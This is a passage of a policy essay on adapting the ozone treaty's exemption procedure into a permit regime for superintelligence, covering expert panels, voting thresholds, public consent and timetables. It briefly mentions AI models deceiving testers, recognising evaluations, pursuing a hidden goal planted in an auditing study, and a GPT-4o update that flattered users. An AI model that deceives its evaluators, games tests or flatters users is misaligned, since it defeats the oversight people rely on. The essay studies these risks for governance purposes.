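Atmospheric scientists could also check their method against known cases. Montzka and colleagues ran the same simulations for two other CFCs and did not find the mismatch they had found for CFC-11. AI evaluators rarely have a model whose true behaviour they already know to check their methods against.

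### Whether the warning would come in time

The obvious objection to relying on later correction is that a delay of five or 11 years did little harm with CFC-11, whereas a mistaken permit for superintelligence might do irreversible harm before anyone had measured anything. On this view, an AI treaty could not safely rely on later correction, even though it succeeded with CFC-11.

A supporter of the ozone approach could answer that problems with AI can be detected earlier, because evaluators can test an AI model before its release. Nobody could detect the illegal CFC-11 until it had escaped into the atmosphere.

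Reports from users can also reveal mistakes quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might expose a problem that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is one of the few cases in which researchers could check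 a safety method against a known answer.

These are good reasons to expect people to discover many AI problems within days or months, but they are weaker for superintelligence. OpenAI could withdraw its update because the flattering model did nothing to prevent it, and the auditing teams were looking for a goal that other people had planted in a much less capable system. Nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a model that understood those methods better than its examiners did.

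The warnings are also more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. A panel has good grounds to keep the ban in place if a model deceives its testers. But if the model passes every test, the panel still has to judge whether it is safe, has recognised the tests, or has a fault nobody thought to look for. The parties to the Protocol could wait for evidence from the atmosphere to resolve some doubts about CFCs, but an AI panel would have to resolve its doubts before it gave permission.

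## What an ozone-style permit procedure for superintelligence would need

If a panel has to resolve its doubts before it gives permission, the treaty has to define when those doubts count as resolved and who acts on the result. Several researchers have drafted parts of such a procedure for AI. They agree that governments should restrict the training of powerful models, but they differ on how much control experts should have over the decision to relax the restrictions.

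### Existing proposals

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed treaty text. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that predates the treaty. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

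Under the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring, test models and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. MIRI's shorter *Summary* says monitored runs would also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

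The draft is less definite about how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a way of dealing with unemployment. But the treaty has no expiry date and the Council can amend it by consensus, so in practice the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to end it, whether or not anyone else had confirmed that the four conditions held.

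Finke found no comparable treaty that sets conditions for its own end. The paper grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement on four criteria. The first is accuracy, which means a condition reflects the real level of risk even when companies work hard to satisfy it without reducing that risk. The second is verifiability, which means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty governments keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

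| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Governments create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Preparedness improves, for example if experts agree that the risk has fallen | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

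Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours the last row and so a condition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to specify that condition, so Finke would leave it for later. Governments would impose the limits for five years and set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would need the parties' acceptance. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to ozone research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

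The weak point of Finke's agreement is that its limits would apparently lapse if the parties could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The agreement ends after five years, and the parties "may agree" to extend it by two. By contrast, the ozone ban stays in place when governments cannot agree on an exemption.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty in which government AI safety institutes set a computing threshold and examine the models above it during training, with access to their internal workings. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they determine that it does, member states have to pause its development. An institute could easily be unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to show that it is dangerous. A treaty that copied the ozone rule on the burden of proof would require a pause in that case too.

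Another proposal would have a panel of leading experts decide when AI has started to accelerate technological development dramatically. The panel would consider benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators, but the decision would rest on its own judgment. The United States would promise in advance to respond to that decision by pausing the most advanced AI development for a month while governments drafted treaties. One reader objected that the panel might act too early, because AI had passed some benchmark when progress was not really exploding. That mistake would delay development by a month, but a panel with the same power to end a ban could make a much worse mistake.

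### A procedure in seven steps

The following illustrative procedure combines the ozone rules with parts of these proposals, and nobody has proposed it in this form. A permit would cover one training run above the treaty's limit. A permit to build a superintelligence would need the same safety finding and vote as ending the ban, because building even one could have much the same effect.

| Step | Taken from the ozone treaty | What an AI treaty has to add |
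| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | A government nominates the use and answers a fixed list of questions | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable |
| Published criteria | The parties adopt the test before anyone applies | A safety test and a stated level of acceptable risk |
| Panel review | A specialist committee questions the applicant and can visit the site | Independent tests, with access to the model's internal workings |
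| Recommendation | The panel recommends the application or reports that it is unable to | A count of the members' judgements, with written dissents |
| Vote | The parties decide, and the ban stays if they do not agree | A check that the panel and the public have given their consent |
| Conditions | The permit states an amount and a period, and the holder reports what it used | Limits on copies and uses, and somebody with the power to stop the run |
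| Expiry and fresh review | The permission lapses unless the holder applies again | A rule for what happens to the trained model |

The main choice in designing the application step is whether a company may apply directly or needs a government to nominate it. A government can reject weak applications early, as the EPA did with several CFC uses, and the other parties can hold it responsible if a company it nominated breaks the terms. But the government may also become the company's advocate. Direct applications would avoid that and would suit an international project with no home government, though the panel would probably receive more applications. Nomination seems better because only governments can enforce the result.

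The procedure would need **published criteria**, and drafters would have to choose between specific tests and a general standard. Finke describes several possible tests. A developer might have to produce a capable model that yields no harmful output in a long trial with paid attackers, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal features. Some researchers want mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, which many developers consider unachievable. Specific tests make it easy to see who has passed, but companies would train their models to pass them. A general standard such as "no unacceptable risk" is harder to game, but leaves more room for dispute over whether a system meets it.

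The procedure would probably work best if it required specific tests as a minimum and a safety case on top of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that regulators in other high-risk industries require developers to show that risks stay below stated levels. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, set a goal that new reactors have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year.

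Developers can often argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious damage, and they can cite tests the model fails as evidence. The developer of a superintelligence could not argue this, because the system would by definition have nearly every ability those tests measure. The developer would have to show that the system would not use these abilities harmfully, or that people could stop it if it tried.

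**Panel review.** TEAP relies mostly on what applicants submit. An AI panel could save time by doing the same, but its own tests seem essential because the applicant knows so much that nobody else does. Those tests would expose trade secrets and perhaps dangerous information. Scher and colleagues would have officials test models in the technical body's own facilities or in monitored ones, and give governments only a summary. National institutes could share the work, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that some tests need such close access that an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other parties would then have to trust the results of the applicant's home institute, so the panel should at least have members from other countries present at the tests.

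Every party to the ozone treaty can take part in a decision on an exemption, whether or not it makes the chemical. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act quickly and because no agreement would work without the United States and China. That is a good argument for giving each of them a veto but a poor one for letting them approve a superintelligence by themselves, since both have leading AI companies that could profit from approval while every other country would share the risk. An AI treaty could require the agreement of both countries and of two-thirds of all parties. If it had as many members as the Montreal Protocol, 198, and all of them voted, an approval would need 132 votes and 67 countries could block it.

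**Conditions.** An ozone permit states a number of tonnes. An AI permit could state the amount of training computation, how many copies the developer may run, where it may run them and what tasks it may give them. It also has to name who can stop the run. Inspectors could act within minutes but might halt an expensive project over a false alarm, whereas governments would be more cautious and much slower. According to MIRI, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a monitored run if it finds something alarming. The same arrangement would suit a permit, with the added rule that only the parties could let the run resume.

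**Expiry and fresh review.** A short permit makes the developer justify itself again with new evidence, but it also makes the work harder to plan and finance. A long permit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A permit for a fixed amount of computation would therefore allow the equivalent of 1.7 times as much after six months and three times as much after a year.

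Expiry would also restrict AI developers less than it restricted CFC users. An inhaler maker that loses its exemption gets no more propellant, but a developer whose permit lapses still has the model, so the permit would have to require the developer to delete it or hand it over to inspectors. That is feasible if people can control the model, so expiry is useful in the early stages but may be worthless in the last, when they may not be able to.

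### Whether the panel should be able to block a permit

TEAP advises the parties, who may ignore its advice. An AI treaty could keep that arrangement, give its own panel a veto over approvals, or let that panel decide alone.

A panel that decided alone would be fast and fairly independent, but Finke expects governments would see its power as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. Scientific training also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear for a possible cure.

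If the panel had a veto, the parties could not approve an application it had rejected, though they could still refuse one it had accepted. The large first exemptions for methyl bromide are a reason to give the panel this power. A government with a leading AI company would have far more at stake than the governments that sought those exemptions, and would press harder. Russia's solvent exemption for 2009 is a small precedent, because a TEAP finding could have cancelled it.

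The case for having experts advise without a veto is that governments answer to their citizens and experts do not. The most serious objection to copying the ozone model is that linking experts to decisions politicises them. A veto makes every appointment to the panel valuable. Once a finding can stop a trillion-dollar industry or release a dangerous technology, governments will nominate people they can rely on, companies will court them, and members will start to choose their words for the effect on the vote. Some of this happened on the methyl bromide committee, with much less money involved. On this view, the IPCC has kept its scientific authority partly because no treaty obliges anyone to act on its reports.

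Supporters of a link can answer that separation has not kept politics out of climate science, as the dispute in Katowice over welcoming an IPCC report showed. If a treaty did not name its experts, each government would choose its own, probably from people who agreed with it, and the decision would be just as political but less constrained by shared evidence.

That answer is fair, but it does not reduce the pressure on panel members. Drafters could reduce it by having governments set the acceptable level of risk when they adopt the criteria, before they know which company will apply. The panel would then judge only whether an application met that level. Conflict-of-interest rules, fixed and staggered terms, and keeping the panel out of negotiations over who pays or benefits would also help. Experts would still disagree about the size of the risk, partly because of their values and temperaments.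 A veto seems justified despite this disagreement for superintelligence, though probably not for smaller increases in computing power, where governments could correct a mistake.

Scher and colleagues' draft gives governments a veto over the experts. If governments and experts could each veto an approval, more applications would be refused. That bias is reasonable if a wrong approval could be irreversible and a refused applicant can reapply the next year.

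### How many experts make a consensus

The Statement's phrase "broad scientific consensus" could mean a small majority or near-unanimity. Suppose a panel has 40 members, like the UN's scientific panel on AI. After reviewing an application, 29 judge that the system meets the safety standard, seven judge that it does not, and four cannot tell. This quite ordinary result would count as consensus if a small majority is enough, but not if near-unanimity is required.

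| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 29 in favour | Members who can block approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of all members | 27 | Approved | 14 |
| Nine-tenths of all members | 36 | Refused | 5 |

How the four undecided members are counted can also change the result. Under a three-quarters rule, 29 votes in favor would fall one short of the 30 needed from the whole panel. If only the 36 members who had reached a view counted, 27 would be enough and the application would pass. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so "cannot tell" should count as a vote against.

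A lower threshold prevents a few permanent opponents from keeping the ban for ever. Just over a quarter of the votes is enough to preserve the whaling moratorium, and a blocking group of five on a panel of 40 would be easier to organise. A higher threshold gives more weight to the minority's fears. Suppose the 29 members who think the system safe each put the chance of a global catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, the four undecided members put it at 5 per cent, and the seven opponents at 20 per cent. The panel's average is then about 4 per cent, although nearly three-quarters of its members think the system safe. On the figures used earlier, a ten-year head start on a cure for Alzheimer's would justify an added risk of only 0.12 percentage points.

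Averaging the estimates would give a member who wanted to block an application a reason to exaggerate. The seven opponents account for 3.5 of the average's 4 percentage points, while the median estimate is still 0.1 per cent. The panel should publish the whole range so that governments can see that the disagreement is about a few large estimates.

Even a very high voting threshold gives little protection against an error that all the experts share. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of the 40 members has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they err independently, the chance that at least 27 of them do so, enough for a two-thirds majority, is about 1 in 2,500. But they would all read the same test results. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the unsafe system passes the tests anyway, and everyone relies on them, the chance of a wrong approval is at least 5 per cent, whether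 the threshold is two-thirds or nine-tenths. Giving some members different evidence, or having a separate team run its own tests, would reduce this risk more than raising the threshold.

The result also depends on who is polled under the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The remaining 62 per cent would narrowly miss a two-thirds majority, even if any chance below 10 per cent counted as safe, which is a very generous standard. The survey is old and covered AI in general, and researchers might answer differently about a particular system with years of evidence behind it. Finke suggests a new survey of experts in the United States and China, but expects that at present it would produce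 contradictory answers with no clear majority.

A panel could examine one application in detail, which thousands of survey respondents could not, but it would be easier to pack with friendly members. The treaty could use the panel to make the finding and a survey to check it. If the two results differed widely, the vote would be delayed until the panel had explained the difference.

TEAP records minority views, and an AI panel should go further. Each dissenter could state which part of the safety case fails and what evidence would change their mind, and the parties would have to answer in writing before they voted. Readers could better judge a dissenter's interests if dissents were signed, but anonymity would protect people who work for an AI company or live under a government that wants the system approved. The panel could keep names confidential but disclose how many dissenters had ties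 to a rival developer. It would also need a deadline for replies, or opponents could prolong the process by asking more questions.

### How the public gives its consent

The ozone treaty has no separate test of public opinion. Citizens influence exemptions only through their governments, which was enough when the exemptions covered a few hundred tonnes of propellant. The Statement's signatories want strong public buy-in to be a separate condition for superintelligence.

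An opinion poll in every member state would be cheap and give comparable numbers. But small changes in wording can shift the results, many people have never thought about the question, and people in some countries would hesitate to answer freely. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI exist for the United States and the United Kingdom but are sparse in most of the world. A referendum would carry more authority, although a government that controlled the media could probably get the result it wanted.

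Each party could instead require its legislature's approval before voting yes at the international meeting. Most countries already do something similar for treaties. Legislators can hear witnesses and answer to voters, which gives the public some control without a new institution. But a vote in a parliament that was not freely elected shows little about what the public wants. Drafters could add polls or citizens' assemblies as published evidence, without requiring a minimum level of support.

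Whatever the method, the public should be asked after the panel has reported, because people cannot sensibly accept a risk that nobody has described to them. The public's answer should also be kept separate from the panel's finding. A 70 per cent vote in favour would not make an unsafe system safe, and the panel should not soften its finding because a system is popular.

### Whether the timetable is too slow

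An ozone exemption takes up to ten months from nomination to decision. AI changes much faster than asthma inhalers did. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months, at an 80 per cent success rate. The table applies these rates, and the estimate of falling computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, to reviews of different lengths.

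| Length of review | Growth in time horizon, doubling every four months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 89 days | Fall in computation needed for the same capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 10.7 times | 2.5 times |

If developers kept working at this speed, the model under review would be badly outdated after ten months, but these rates come from a world without a ban. A treaty that limited computing power and restricted research would slow progress, though nobody knows by how much. The applicant also could not train the new system while it waited, so a slow review would mainly delay the benefits. Ten months is not obviously too long for a decision that may be irreversible, and it might be too short.

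Countries outside the treaty are a bigger problem. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a close rival that had not joined could catch up during a single ozone-length review. It could also build data centres for advanced AI quickly. The fastest build so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The longer period gives the other members more time to respond, but a government determined to leave might not observe it.

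The evidence can also go out of date while the panel reads it. Scher and colleagues mention that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. The panel should therefore review a fixed version of the model, repeat the main tests shortly before the vote, and withdraw its recommendation if the results have changed.

The limits need a faster timetable than the permits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports proposals to revise computing thresholds anywhere from once a year to every couple of months. A technical body could tighten them within days, under the 30-day rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, while loosening them would require the full review. The yearly meeting would then be a problem only for applicants, and a standing council could meet more often if several applicants were waiting.

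### What governments have agreed so far

Nothing like this procedure is close to adoption, but in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue's name overstates its focus on superintelligence, because the Trump administration uses that word to mean AI in general.

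The next round of US-China talks was due to take place in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about their differences. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

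These plans overlap with an early part of the path that MIRI's researchers think could lead to their treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. They would then open secure channels, disclose what their most important systems can do and give each other notice of large training runs. Verifiable limits would come later. The incident channel and the exchange on testing roughly fit the second stage, but neither government has promised to give notice of training runs or to limit them.

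Companies have gone a little further in their public statements. Six have signed the voluntary White House accord, and Finke reports that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their support would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it would not bind a company that changed its mind or a government that had never agreed.

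The main obstacle is that the leading countries would have to give up the right to decide alone. The ozone treaty required something similar, but its members could block trade with outsiders and pay poorer countries to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites evidence that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement, and describes a proposal under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That might persuade most countries, but it would have less effect on the United States or China, which could each build advanced AI without much help from the other's market.

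Governments could still try out the expert panel before they agree on the rest of the procedure. A panel with members from both countries could assess models that companies already plan to release, vote under several thresholds, record its dissents and publish its predictions, all without legal force. A year or two later, anyone could compare the predictions with what the models had done. TEAP had no such trial before its first halon decisions, but its members already knew what halons did to the ozone layer. An AI panel would have to learn how to judge safety as it worked, and it would be better to make its first mistakes on systems that people can still withdraw.
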